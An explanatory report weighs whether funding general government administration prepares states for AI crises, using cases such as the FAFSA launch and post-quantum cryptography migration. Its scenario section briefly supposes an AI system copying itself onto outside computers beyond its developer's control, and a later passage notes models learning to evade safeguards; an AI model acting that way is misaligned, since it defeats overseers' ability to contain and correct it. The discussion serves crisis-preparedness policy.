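# General state capacity as preparation for transformative AI

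## What is state capacity, and what would it mean to fund it as preparation for AI?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, such as collecting taxes, inspecting factories and paying benefits. Scholars first used the idea to compare countries over long stretches of history, and reformers in rich democracies now use it to describe failures at home. A newer argument is that if advanced AI brings sudden emergencies, governments will have to hire, buy, gather facts and make decisions quickly, so a philanthropist who worries about AI might sensibly fund civil-service reform or better administration in ordinary departments. Hardly anyone disputes that better government is good, but it is much less clear whether AI is a good reason to pay for it.

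### The parts of capacity

Definitions of state capacity differ mostly in breadth. The Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* counts three abilities: raising taxes, keeping order and providing public goods. The argument about AI mostly concerns the administrative work involved in providing public goods. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, defines state capacity more simply as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals, and complains that agencies only partly carry out the laws American legislatures pass.

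According to Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an agency needs legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and "implementation muscle" to carry out a law. The World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity* adds information systems and management, along with accountability, independence and transparency, which affect whether an agency uses its abilities in the public interest. Together, these lists give five working parts (legal authority, money, people, information and the ability to implement), and an agency can have most of them and still fail.

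For example, in December 2020 the US Congress passed the FAFSA Simplification Act. It cut the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), the form students fill in to get federal grants and loans, from more than 100 questions to as few as 18 for some applicants. The Department of Education asked for another year to prepare, and Congress agreed. The new form still came out three months late, at the end of December 2023, and students could open it for less than an hour on each of the first two days. In *FAFSA*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, Emrey-Arras (2024) described more than 40 technical faults and a call centre that left nearly three-quarters of calls unanswered over five months. By late August 2024, about 9 percent fewer first-time applicants had sent in a form than a year earlier, with the largest drops among poorer students.

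The department had the legal authority it needed and, on the face of it, enough money, since the contract for the new processing system was worth up to about $121.7 million. But it was short of staff. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the call centre had 902 workers in the first month, compared with 1,649 the year before. GAO's *Department of Education* (2024) adds that the department had gone through six chief information officers since the project began in February 2021, and that it did not know about most of the faults until launch. In implementing the system, managers dropped 18 of 25 key requirements from the first version, including the means to work out a student's final eligibility and send it to colleges, and let acceptance testing begin with 26 of 48 readiness checks incomplete.

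The next year's form launched with few reported problems, but GAO's *Department of Education* (2025) found that officials could not give the status of the whole system because they had stopped tracking its requirements. As of June 2026, five of the six recommendations from 2024 were still open. So one good launch is weak evidence that an agency could manage the next hard one. *Beyond state capacity* similarly notes that capacity refers to what a bureaucracy could do, which usually differs from what it does.

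Practitioners tend to rank people first among the five parts. In Geyiktepe's summary of a Harvard Kennedy School panel, Pahlka says that civil servants give this answer when she asks them what reform most depends on, and that the US civil service has had no substantial reform since 1978. It is meant to be a merit civil service, in which agencies hire and promote officials by competence and cannot dismiss them for political reasons. This system grew out of the Pendleton Act of 1883, which was intended to replace the practice of giving jobs to political friends.

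Practice has drifted far from that principle. In 2017 a young security researcher, Jack Cable, beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, then applied for a job there. As Pahlka tells it, a personnel officer could not match the programming tools on his résumé to the wording of the job description and rejected him at the first screen. The office suggested he sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. The merit rules did not require this kind of screening. The government has since successfully piloted a process in which specialists assess applicants for specialist jobs.

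### General capacity, AI-specific capacity and the size of the state

General state capacity is the hiring, procurement, data systems and management that serve every policy area. For example, letting engineers assess engineering applicants improves hiring for a tax agency as much as for a cyber-defence team. AI-specific capacity is the staff, legal powers and equipment devoted to understanding, testing or regulating AI. The clearest American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that assesses advanced AI systems. Watney estimates that a CAISI able to do all the tasks assigned to it in the government's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year.

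The two overlap in places. When the Biden administration wanted more AI specialists, the federal personnel office let agencies bypass some of the usual hiring rules for those posts. That worked around a general weakness in federal hiring for AI posts without fixing it for others. Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks the distinction matters less than it seems, because capable institutions have the same building blocks whether they work on AI, housing or energy. Yet the institutions Watney most wants are nearly all AI-specific: an accident investigator for AI, a reserve of engineers with security clearances, and a laboratory that tests the limits of what models can do on dangerous tasks. A funder could accept the argument about building blocks and still fund only AI-specific institutions.

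Capacity is also separate from the goals it serves. Broadstreet's *State capacity* treats it as the link between what political leaders intend and what happens, and capacity can serve bad intentions too. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes infrastructural power, a state's reach into society, from despotic power, what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone. That distinction bears on how much a funder should worry about capacity being misused.

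State capacity is different from the size of the state. *State-Building* (Fukuyama 2004) puts the scope of a state's activities on one axis and the strength of its institutions on another. A government can do a few tasks well or many badly, so a donor can favour stronger agencies without favouring more of them.

### What the capacity indices measure

The best-known measure is the World Bank's government effectiveness score, one of six governance indicators it publishes for over 200 economies. The score measures how households, firms and expert raters perceive public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of government decisions. Analysts put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, average the answers within each source, and combine the sources with a statistical model that gives more weight to the more precise ones (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance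 Indicators*). Since December 2025 the Bank has also reported the score on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for an imaginary country with top marks from every worldwide source.

The questions listed in the World Bank's *Government Effectiveness (GE)* (2025) cover everyday matters of government, including seaports, trains, roads, primary schools, electricity supply, tax administration and the quality of the bureaucracy. Civil defence and public warnings about epidemics appear only in surveys of Arab and African countries.

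The other common measure comes from V-Dem, an academic project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. Our World in Data's *Rigorous and impartial public administration* (2026) reproduces the scale, which runs from 0, where officials ignore the law and bias is rampant, to 4, where they generally respect the law fully and bias is very limited. The scale measures fairness more than ability. Fukuyama observes in *What is Governance* that a state could be highly impartial and still lack the capacity to act effectively.

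Neither measure shows whether a government is ready for a kind of emergency it has never faced. People can rate the trains they ride, but nobody has watched their government deal with an AI system that its developer cannot shut down. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ideology, expectations and recent events can sway perceptions. According to the Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?*, Britain's effectiveness score has fallen by 0.65 since 2005 on the older scale of roughly −2.5 to 2.5, a larger drop than Afghanistan's. That drop could reflect worse services, higher expectations or a sour national mood, and the score alone doesn't show which. National averages also hide differences between agencies, which is why Kim, Kumar and colleagues, in *Institutional Capacity for Policy Implementation*, prefer to measure each public institution against its own mandate.

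Covid-19 was a rare test of such indices, including some that experts had designed for pandemics. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries after adjusting for age, income and other conditions that governments cannot quickly change. The preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were associated with fewer infections. The World Bank's effectiveness score, which the paper also tested, had no association with the share who died.

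The Economics Observatory's simpler comparison points the other way, with effectiveness scores accounting for 29 percent of the variation between countries in excess deaths (deaths above the pre-pandemic trend), against 15 percent for income per person. But *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a pattern can mislead. Across 59 countries, higher preparedness scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The scores had mostly picked out the richer and more stable countries, so they are a poor guide to whether the United States would do better than Britain, or whether a reform would improve its own performance.

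Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the indices. They argue that countries with good surveillance count more of their dead, which makes them look worse than they are, and that the indices were meant to find gaps. They see capacity as necessary but not sufficient, and say the indices miss political leadership, trust and the ability to adapt. That seems right, and it is awkward for a funder, because those are the things a grant for better administration is least likely to improve. Researchers could debate this for Covid because they had death counts, but they have no comparable record for AI crises.

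### Transformative AI and AI crises

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't specify how the technology works or when it will arrive. Estimates of the arrival date, known as AI timelines, matter a good deal to anyone funding slow reforms.

An AI crisis is a narrower concept. It is a sudden event, caused or enabled by AI, that requires government action within hours to months. Crises could come well before AI transforms anything, and much of the transformation could be too gradual to count as a crisis. Watney expects policy to move in bursts after such events. Watney does not claim to know the trigger, but suggests possibilities such as a major cyber attack or strong evidence that a company's internal AI systems are misbehaving.

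Four hypothetical cases illustrate the range of possible crises. In a cyber crisis, attackers could use AI to find a flaw in software that most hospitals run, and break in faster than the hospitals can install a fix. A biological crisis might start with a cluster of unexplained illness, which investigators trace to a pathogen that someone built with an AI system's help. In the labour market, firms could replace a large share of their office staff within a few months, sending millions of people to unemployment offices. Those offices could struggle to cope, since Pahlka found that one American state's unemployment insurance ran on 7,119 pages of regulations. A loss-of-control crisis would begin when an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and its developer can neither find every copy nor switch them off.

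### Three versions of the funding claim

The weak version of the claim is that general reform helps somewhat with AI. Supporting it takes only one plausible way that better administration could lead to a better-handled crisis. Pahlka comes close to describing one when arguing that responsible use of AI within government will depend far more on competence than on rules. Accepting the weak version also commits a funder to very little, since almost any useful public spending helps somewhat with almost any emergency.

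The middle version is that the AI benefit should raise the priority of general reform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation funds only projects that yield at least 10 units of benefit per dollar, and that a civil-service reform yields 8 from ordinary gains such as faster benefit payments and fewer failed computer systems. If better handling of AI crises adds half a unit, the weak version is true, but the foundation still won't fund the reform. If it adds 3, the total is 11, and the foundation should fund the reform because of the AI benefit.

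So the middle version depends on how large the benefit is and whether it comes in time. Watney's remark that good outcomes in different policy areas are correlated gives it some support, but Jang and colleagues also found a correlation between preparedness and survival before they compared similar cases.

In the strong version, AI readiness should be the main reason to fund general reform. This requires the AI benefit to be larger than all the ordinary benefits combined, and larger than the benefit of spending the same money on AI-specific capacity. McBride (2025) comes closest to this view in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, which calls capable bureaucracies essential for guiding countries through the AI era and a neglected factor alongside computing power, energy, talent and capital. But the essay is about rivalry between states and does not compare different uses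 of a grant.

The strong version would also change what a funder supports first. Someone who funds reform for its everyday benefits might start with housing permits or the student-aid form. A funder whose main reason is AI would start with the offices that would have to respond in the first week of a crisis.

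## How would better general administration change the course of an AI crisis?

A government facing an AI crisis has to notice the problem, decide who is in charge, act, and keep responding until the problem is over. Weak general administration can slow it down at every step, mostly through familiar problems such as vacant posts, bad records, slow purchasing and unclear legal powers.

In the loss-of-control case, an AI system copies itself onto rented computers. The first people to notice would probably work for the developer or the company renting out the computers. California has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that such laws assume there is an office that can understand a report and act on it. If the agency has been trying for nine months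 to hire the engineer who should read the report, the report may sit in an inbox for days.

The next delay comes from deciding which agency is responsible. A cyber agency, the police and the intelligence services might each have some claim to the case and wait for another to act. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyber attack and Covid-19 rather than before them.

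The government then needs a legal power to act, for example to make a cloud company shut down machines. American agencies take four years on average to make a rule by publishing a draft and collecting comments, according to a GAO figure that Pahlka cites. They can skip the comments in an emergency, and hiring and purchasing rules have emergency exceptions too. These exceptions make ordinary process matter less in a crisis, but they don't supply staff or information. An official can waive a comment period in an afternoon and still have no list of which computers the department owns.

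Sustaining the response takes routine administration. An emergency team can work nights for two weeks, but after that the agency needs relief staff, a budget and contracts renewed on time, and it must still do its normal work.

### Replacing weakened cryptography

In December 2026 governments had to respond to a real but fairly mild case. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check that a login or software update is genuine. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the affected methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not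 affect the "post-quantum" standards, newer methods that the US standards institute NIST has approved to withstand future quantum computers.

Nobody had reported an attack, and governments already planned to adopt the new standards in the 2030s or sooner. So the case tests how agencies handle a problem they had years to prepare for.

The companies supplied the AI expertise when they found the weaknesses, but judging the findings takes cryptographers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which discusses earlier discoveries from July, explains that if an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. It adds that if a discovery only makes an attack somewhat faster, experts often have to check the reasoning, and even a computer-checked proof is useful only if someone has stated the right theorem. Britain's National Cyber Security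 Centre (NCSC) learned of the December discovery through classified American channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The public messages were less clear. On 2 December three US agencies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to a different cryptographic result, which Anthropic had published two days earlier. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Better coordination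 might have helped, but some of the confusion came from secrecy, which officials had good reason to maintain because naming the methods would have told attackers where to look.

Every agency that uses the weak methods then has to replace them, and almost none of that work needs AI expertise. A benefits department, for example, would start by finding and listing the cryptography in its website, staff login cards, links to banks and the products it has bought from dozens of suppliers. The White House's strategy (2024) had already called a complete and continuing inventory a key baseline for the move to new cryptography. Yet FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that experts on a May 2026 panel said many agencies could not confidently identify the cryptography protecting their systems.

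Next the department has to buy replacements, since it can't rewrite most of its suppliers' software. A June 2026 memo from the White House budget office told agencies to make sure the software they buy meets the new standards. According to Washington Technology's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026), the memo did not explicitly require vendors to submit timetables, so agency staff have to write the requirements into their purchases themselves. Matishak and Martin report an NSA warning that equipment bought without the new protections might later need costly replacement.

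Engineers then have to test whether each system still works with the others it exchanges data with, because the new methods generally use larger keys and signatures, which can cause trouble for older equipment. Finally, the department switches over, starting with its most sensitive data. Speed matters because adversaries are already copying encrypted files to decrypt later, and switching in 2030 can't protect a file copied in 2027.

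GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out three practices to prepare for this work. It attributed this to a lack of cryptography expertise, processes for making inventories and estimating costs, and plans for testing. The first is a shortage of specialists, but the others are ordinary management failures. The report is the public version of a restricted one from September 2025, so agencies may have improved since, particularly after a presidential order in June 2026 set firm deadlines. Even so, they had known about the problem for years without making basic preparations.

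Britain's experience suggests a limit to what better administration would add. Martin reports that about 70 percent of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get this protection without doing anything. Government reform matters most for the rest, including old or custom-built systems that no supplier will update automatically.

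The response will also have to last. The June order requires the most important US federal systems to adopt the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, with everything finished by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. The comparison is a little unfair because government departments have many old systems, but the gap is still several years.

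Agencies may have to replace their encryption again. A separate result from Anthropic lowered the NSA's long-term confidence in structured lattices, a kind of mathematics used in some of the new standards, though the NSA left those standards unchanged. The NSA now wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one method for another without rebuilding a whole system (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That is a good argument for lasting improvements in records and purchasing over a one-off rescue, but a funder could support those improvements directly without trying to reform the civil service.

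### A surge of unemployment claims

Responding to a labour-market crisis needs even less AI expertise. New Jersey has 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance rules. In ChinaTalk's interview *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Pahlka says such a programme handles few claims in normal times but may have to handle ten or twenty times as many in a crisis. Complicated rules make that harder because more claims need human review and new staff take longer to train.

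Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state normally gets 10,000 claims a week. Its software settles 80 percent of them, and 100 examiners handle the other 2,000. If claims rise tenfold, 20,000 a week need an examiner, and the backlog grows by 18,000 a week. Doubling the staff cuts that growth to 16,000, even if the recruits know the rules from the first day. But if simpler rules let the software settle 96 percent of claims, only 4,000 a week need an examiner, and the larger staff can keep up.

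AI could help find redundant rules and draft shorter ones. Pahlka cautions that it can't get the new version through a legislature, and that even silly rules benefit some people. Some rules also serve a purpose. States check why unemployment claimants left their last job, for instance, because they don't want to pay everyone who resigns. Pahlka thinks this check takes a lot of work and might do little for the programme's purpose, but changing it would still be a political choice.

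The page count is only a rough sign of how the programme would cope, since many rules may apply to few people. Recessions are also reason enough to fix the office, and one that could handle a severe recession could probably handle the first months of AI layoffs. AI adds much to the case only if it might cause a larger or faster surge in claims. Unemployment insurance pays people for a limited number of weeks, so if their jobs never came back, legislators would need a different policy, however quickly the office paid claims.

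### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka attributes this state of government to the "cascade of rigidity". Lawmakers write a reasonably flexible rule, and each layer of officials turns it into more specific instructions, until the people doing the work have little room for judgement.

Pahlka's main example is a federal information-security law that offers a menu of about 300 safeguards. A software team should choose the ones that suit its system and spend its time testing them. Pahlka writes that teams instead routinely have to implement all 300, which can add months or even years. This happens because managers at several levels have to approve a launch, and most lack the knowledge to judge which safeguards matter. If something goes wrong, they will have to explain why they let the team skip some, but nobody is likely to blame them personally for a late launch. So one nervous official can hold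 up a sensible plan and leave the team less time for the testing that would make the system safer.

This could matter in a crisis because an urgent replacement for a weak system may need the same approvals. It could also make new orders less useful than they look. Pahlka argues that giving an agency an instruction doesn't help it carry that instruction out, especially when it must also obey decades of earlier ones. The cryptography audit fits that argument fairly well, since agencies had guidance on how to prepare and none had fully followed it.

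Rules about AI can become more rigid in the same way. In one case, a health official told researchers that some programmes sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms", a word that covers most ordinary data analysis. Someone eventually corrected the mistake. Pahlka's examples are persuasive about how the cascade works, but she chose them as a reformer, and we can't tell from them how often it causes serious delay. They also come from normal times, and Pahlka says in the ChinaTalk interview that American government tends to change in crises. Her example is the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website.

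### The adoption gap

Governments may also need to use AI to respond to problems that AI causes. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind companies in using AI, which could leave officials unable to understand or oversee what companies are doing. At the time, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would handle many crises were further behind, although the number of AI uses those agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

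Vaintrob warns that governments slow to adopt AI now could adopt it recklessly later. After a crisis or a conspicuous failure, agencies might rush to install AI systems with little testing and few staff who understand them. By then the systems would probably be more powerful, and the government might depend on a handful of suppliers with more bargaining power. An agency that had started earlier, with low-risk tasks, would have had time to learn what goes wrong.

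The argument assumes that the gap will keep growing, that AI would make agencies better at responding, and that agencies can adopt AI gradually without creating worse dangers. The last assumption is the weakest. Vaintrob acknowledges that people who control government AI systems could misuse them, and that agencies might come to depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee. She therefore favours measures that help with both speed and safety, including technical hiring, easier purchasing and better data systems. These measures largely build general capacity, so this is one of the more direct arguments for linking ordinary reform to AI risk.

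Later evidence suggests that the causes of the gap remain. In the ChinaTalk interview, Pahlka says that almost the whole federal government and most states have failed to adapt to the sharp fall in the cost of writing software. Their contracts still pay suppliers for people to write code, and purchasing rules and legal reviews hold back leaders who want to change this. She also criticises a New York law which, as she describes it, stops agencies from changing a public servant's job because of AI. This is one practitioner's account, and it doesn't measure how far behind governments are.

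As a cheaper precaution for a government that stays slow, Vaintrob also proposes organising teams of outside AI experts who could join agencies quickly in an emergency. They would be useful for choosing and testing AI systems but less so for working out which old databases an unemployment office has, so they could replace only part of what general reform would provide.

### Keeping options open

Perhaps the best reason to invest in broad capacity is that nobody knows what the crisis will be. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the related argument that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. It starts from four assumptions: transformative AI could arrive within ten years, its abilities and dangers are very uncertain, a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and the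 necessary institutions will take years to build. If all four are true, governments that waited until the danger was obvious would start too late.

That seems right, but most of what they propose is specific to AI. They want AI companies to report more to government, legal protection for employees who reveal dangers, better testing of models and stronger security at AI laboratories. Like Watney, they mainly want institutions that can deal with AI. Their proposals most clearly linked to general capacity are faster hiring and better information sharing between agencies. They call recruiting and keeping talented people the most important factor, and want government to employ more experts than current work requires, so that some are available in an emergency.

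They also say governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping options open, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. This does little to help a philanthropist with a fixed budget choose between a new AI testing team and a better personnel system, since both could meet that standard. Uncertainty favours general reform only if the reform would help in enough different crises to make up for helping less in each one.

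### Which crises could existing institutions handle?

Mengesha and colleagues have tried out a method for answering that kind of question. They built a library of 28 scenarios covering loss of control, power concentration, biological attacks and cyber attacks. They chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, including both intended and accidental harm. They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each pair of scenario and capability, a rater judges whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

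In the pilot, the team found that existing institutions could partly cover biological and cyber crises, but governments would have to prepare much more in advance for loss of control and power concentration. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If that is right, an agency could get much better at hiring and purchasing and still fail because it had no way to contain the system.

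When the team asked which capabilities would help without causing serious harm, mobilising institutions ranked near the top. But it could decisively change the outcome in just 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing an AI system in use, which ranked first on that measure. Broad coordination therefore seemed to help a little in almost every scenario, while the more specialised ability to contain a system helped a great deal in fewer of them.

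These results deserve very little weight. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Different scenarios or raters could easily have changed the results, and the team describes the numbers as illustrative.

The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so they can't be used to measure how much general competence is worth. If real agencies are less competent than that, the pilot may be too optimistic about biological and cyber crises, and ordinary reform would then help most with those. For loss of control, the pilot suggests that even a competent government would need special preparation. The team's first recommendations require little effort in either case: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which working relationships with AI companies and allied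 regulators already exist. A government could do both without first reforming its civil service.

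## Do state capacity libertarianism and the abundance agenda give reasons to expect AI readiness?

The best-known recent arguments for repairing American government came from people who mostly wanted economic growth, housing and railways. If their reforms would also prepare a government for an AI crisis, a funder could get some of that preparation from work that others already support.

### State capacity libertarianism

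Libertarians usually want the state to do less. In *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the smarter ones had moved towards a view he called state capacity libertarianism, which holds that markets need a strong, competent but limited state. One of that state's main duties would be to maintain and extend capitalism. It would also keep foreign governments out of elections, write workable laws for intellectual property and the internet, and support infrastructure, science and nuclear power.

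Like Fukuyama, Cowen distinguishes a state's strength from its size. He thinks Denmark's government should be smaller, but counts the country among the freer and more secure ones. He blames many failures in the United States on too much regulation, and many others, including poor schools, traffic jams and badly spent budgets, on weak capacity. He argues that even someone who wants to privatise schools needs the government to run them better in the meantime. He also warns that capacity can be very dangerous when it grows fast, as it once did in Germany and Japan.

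Other libertarians objected. David Henderson replied that Cowen's proposals contradict libertarianism and that free markets could already achieve most of his aims (summarised in Murphy and O'Reilly, 2020). A critic at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, complained that Cowen hadn't explained how to measure capacity or which areas the state should stay out of. That is a large gap for anyone applying the idea to AI, since a "strong state" could mean one that hires engineers quickly or one with the power to seize a data centre.

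Cowen's post doesn't mention AI, but in March 2025 he asked Pahlka how government should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)* (2025). The discussion turned to benefits offices, where Pahlka hoped AI would take over paperwork so that caseworkers could spend more time with clients. Cowen thought AI would soon be able to listen to the clients too, and judge their cases better. This exchange was about running services in ordinary times. Pahlka's earlier comment that she would judge a government less by whether it fails than by how fast it recovers is more relevant to crises.

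### The abundance agenda

The abundance agenda aims to remove procedural barriers so that government and markets can build more housing, energy, infrastructure and science. Its best-known statement is *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. In 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*, Klein says that American government came to value delay because it gives officials time to find people or places that a project might harm. Delay also gives opponents "veto points", stages at which they can hold the project up. These opponents may not care about the harm the law is meant to prevent, and they can stop the project without winning in court if the delay makes it too expensive.

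California's high-speed railway is a central example. When voters set money aside for it in 2008, the state expected to finish around 2020 for about $33 billion. By 2025 no section was carrying passengers, and the estimate for the full line had reached $110 billion. Officials began environmental review of the route in 2012 and still hadn't finished at the end of 2024. They also faced lawsuits and made side deals with towns, such as rebuilding a playground.

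Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* (2025) puts such failures in a longer history. *Why nothing works, with Marc Dunkelman* (Kabaservice, 2025) summarises the book as arguing that American progressives have swung between giving power to strong institutions and giving ordinary people the means to resist them. In an essay excerpted in Bunk's *How Progressives Broke the Government*, Dunkelman writes that Vietnam, Watergate and the civil-rights movement turned reformers against an establishment they had helped to build. His favourite example is New York's Penn Station, where Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of the most powerful Democrats in the country, made a new train hall his top priority in the early 1990s. He secured the money and everyone's agreement, but the hall didn't open until 2021.

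Procedure explains these cases well, but probably not every stalled project. Klein concedes that people in some places told him they had loosened their permit rules and still couldn't build, because the projects weren't profitable at current interest rates.

### Watney's case for joining abundance to AI

Caleb Watney became Coefficient Giving's managing director of public policy in July 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he oversees its US AI policy work, its Abundance and Growth Fund and its government relations. He previously co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science funding, skilled immigration and AI. Coefficient Giving had supported the think tank from early on.

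Watney doubts that any single breakthrough, law or treaty will settle how AI turns out. He expects institutions to keep correcting themselves as the facts change. Two or three years ago, he writes, the consensus in AI safety was to train models on research about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) so that they would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out, because models can learn from it to evade safeguards. A regulator that had required the earlier practice would now have to reverse its rule.

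Watney wants institutions that are wise as well as capable. A wise institution knows the limits of its knowledge, acts decisively when it has to, and contains the damage when it is wrong. Better hiring could bring in people with good judgement, but faster purchasing or permitting wouldn't.

He argues for treating AI and abundance together mainly because they share building blocks, which he thinks make good outcomes correlated. For example, he expects a government that responds quickly to biological and cyber weaknesses exposed by AI to be better at speeding up trials of AI-designed drugs. Failures in one area can also spread to the other. A scandal over government use of AI could set back efforts to build state capacity for years, and slow security vetting already keeps many foreign-born researchers out of classified talks between AI laboratories and government.

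Watney also has political reasons. A programme with visible benefits may attract a broader coalition than one that only warns of danger. Contacts and knowledge also carry over from one policy area to another. A congressional aide who worked on visas may later help with science funding, and someone who knows infrastructure permits will understand what holds up data centres. Watney expects energy, housing and clinical trials to become tighter bottlenecks as AI makes analysis cheap.

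Much of this is an argument for running the two programmes from one office. A grant-maker's contacts in Congress help pass bills, but they don make an agency better at handling an emergency. Shared building blocks would make it better, and Watney supports this claim with plausible examples, but gives no case in which fixing one agency's problems helped another through a crisis.

Watney's historical examples also partly support creating new institutions rather than repairing existing ones. The United States created NASA and the defence research agency DARPA within a year of the Soviet Union launching the satellite Sputnik, and it formed the Department of Homeland Security after the September 2001 attacks. He concludes that reformers should have draft laws and trained people ready before the next shock.

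### Does capacity cause good outcomes or only accompany them?

The economist Bryan Caplan had already criticised the step from correlation to cause. In Bet On It's *"State Capacity" is Sleight of Hand*, he imagines a theory that societies succeed because they have "social capacity", which we detect by seeing that they succeed. The theory correctly predicts that good outcomes go together (almost Watney's phrase) but doesn't explain why. Caplan thinks state capacity research has a similar flaw. Its scholars don't count a state as capable just for being large or centralised, and they count waste against it, so their claim comes close to saying that good government is good. Good government might also be a product of wealth, trust or freedom.

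If public trust makes a country good at both recruiting officials and handling emergencies, a funder who pays for better recruitment will get better recruitment but little improvement in how the country handles emergencies.

The economic historian Mark Koyama, who co-wrote the survey Caplan criticised, replies in *Koyama Responds on State Capacity*. He accepts that a sceptic can always find another explanation for a single study's results, but he thinks many studies with similar results deserve weight, especially when some of them trace specific causal channels. He credits modern growth to invention and markets, and gives state capacity the narrower role of helping to explain why war didn't destroy prosperity in Britain as it had in Renaissance Italy and Song China.

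Geloso and Salter (2018), in *State Capacity and Economic Development*, note that no society has been both highly developed and weakly governed for long. They argue that a rich society without a strong state attracts attack, so it either builds a strong state or loses to one. Researchers then see only the survivors, whose wealth seems to come from state capacity. Writing for AIER, a free-market research institute, they suggest that a fairer test would be to take a rich, weakly governed society that a stronger state absorbed and estimate how it would have fared if it had stayed as it was. They still favour effective government.

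Newer statistical work doesn't settle the question. In Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and economic development* (2024), Cowen quotes a paper by Trung Vu, which estimates that a rise of one standard deviation in state capacity predicts income per person about 6 to 7 percent higher. Such a rise is roughly the difference between an average country and one with more state capacity than five in six countries. The estimate is less than half of what conventional methods imply. Cowen liked the conclusion but wasn't sure that such results show more than a correlation among good things.

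The argument about AI, though, requires only that capable states come through shocks better, not that capacity causes prosperity. Koyama roughly agrees with Geloso and Salter on that narrower point. But the shocks they have in mind are wars, and they are comparing states that could tax and defend themselves with states that couldn't. The United States and Britain have long been able to do both, so this history is weak evidence that faster federal hiring would help in a cyber attack.

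### Which abundance reforms would help in an AI crisis?

In SSRC's *A Conservative Law of Abundance?*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley sorts the abundance agenda into deregulation, state capacity and public investment. Deregulation covers permits and zoning (rules on what people may build where). State capacity covers the civil service, purchasing and the courts' power to review what agencies do. The reforms most useful in an AI crisis mostly fall under state capacity.

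Hiring would help in all four of the hypothetical crises described earlier, and purchasing would help in nearly as many. Agencies would have to buy replacement software in a cyber crisis, tests and protective equipment in a biological one, and probably outside expertise in a loss-of-control case.

Clinical-trial reform would matter in a biological crisis, when doctors would need to learn quickly whether a treatment works, but it would have to make more trials possible, not just shorten the paperwork for ordinary drugs. Regulators can already relax their requirements in an emergency, as American regulators did for Covid vaccines, but they can't instantly create hospitals that are ready to enrol patients.

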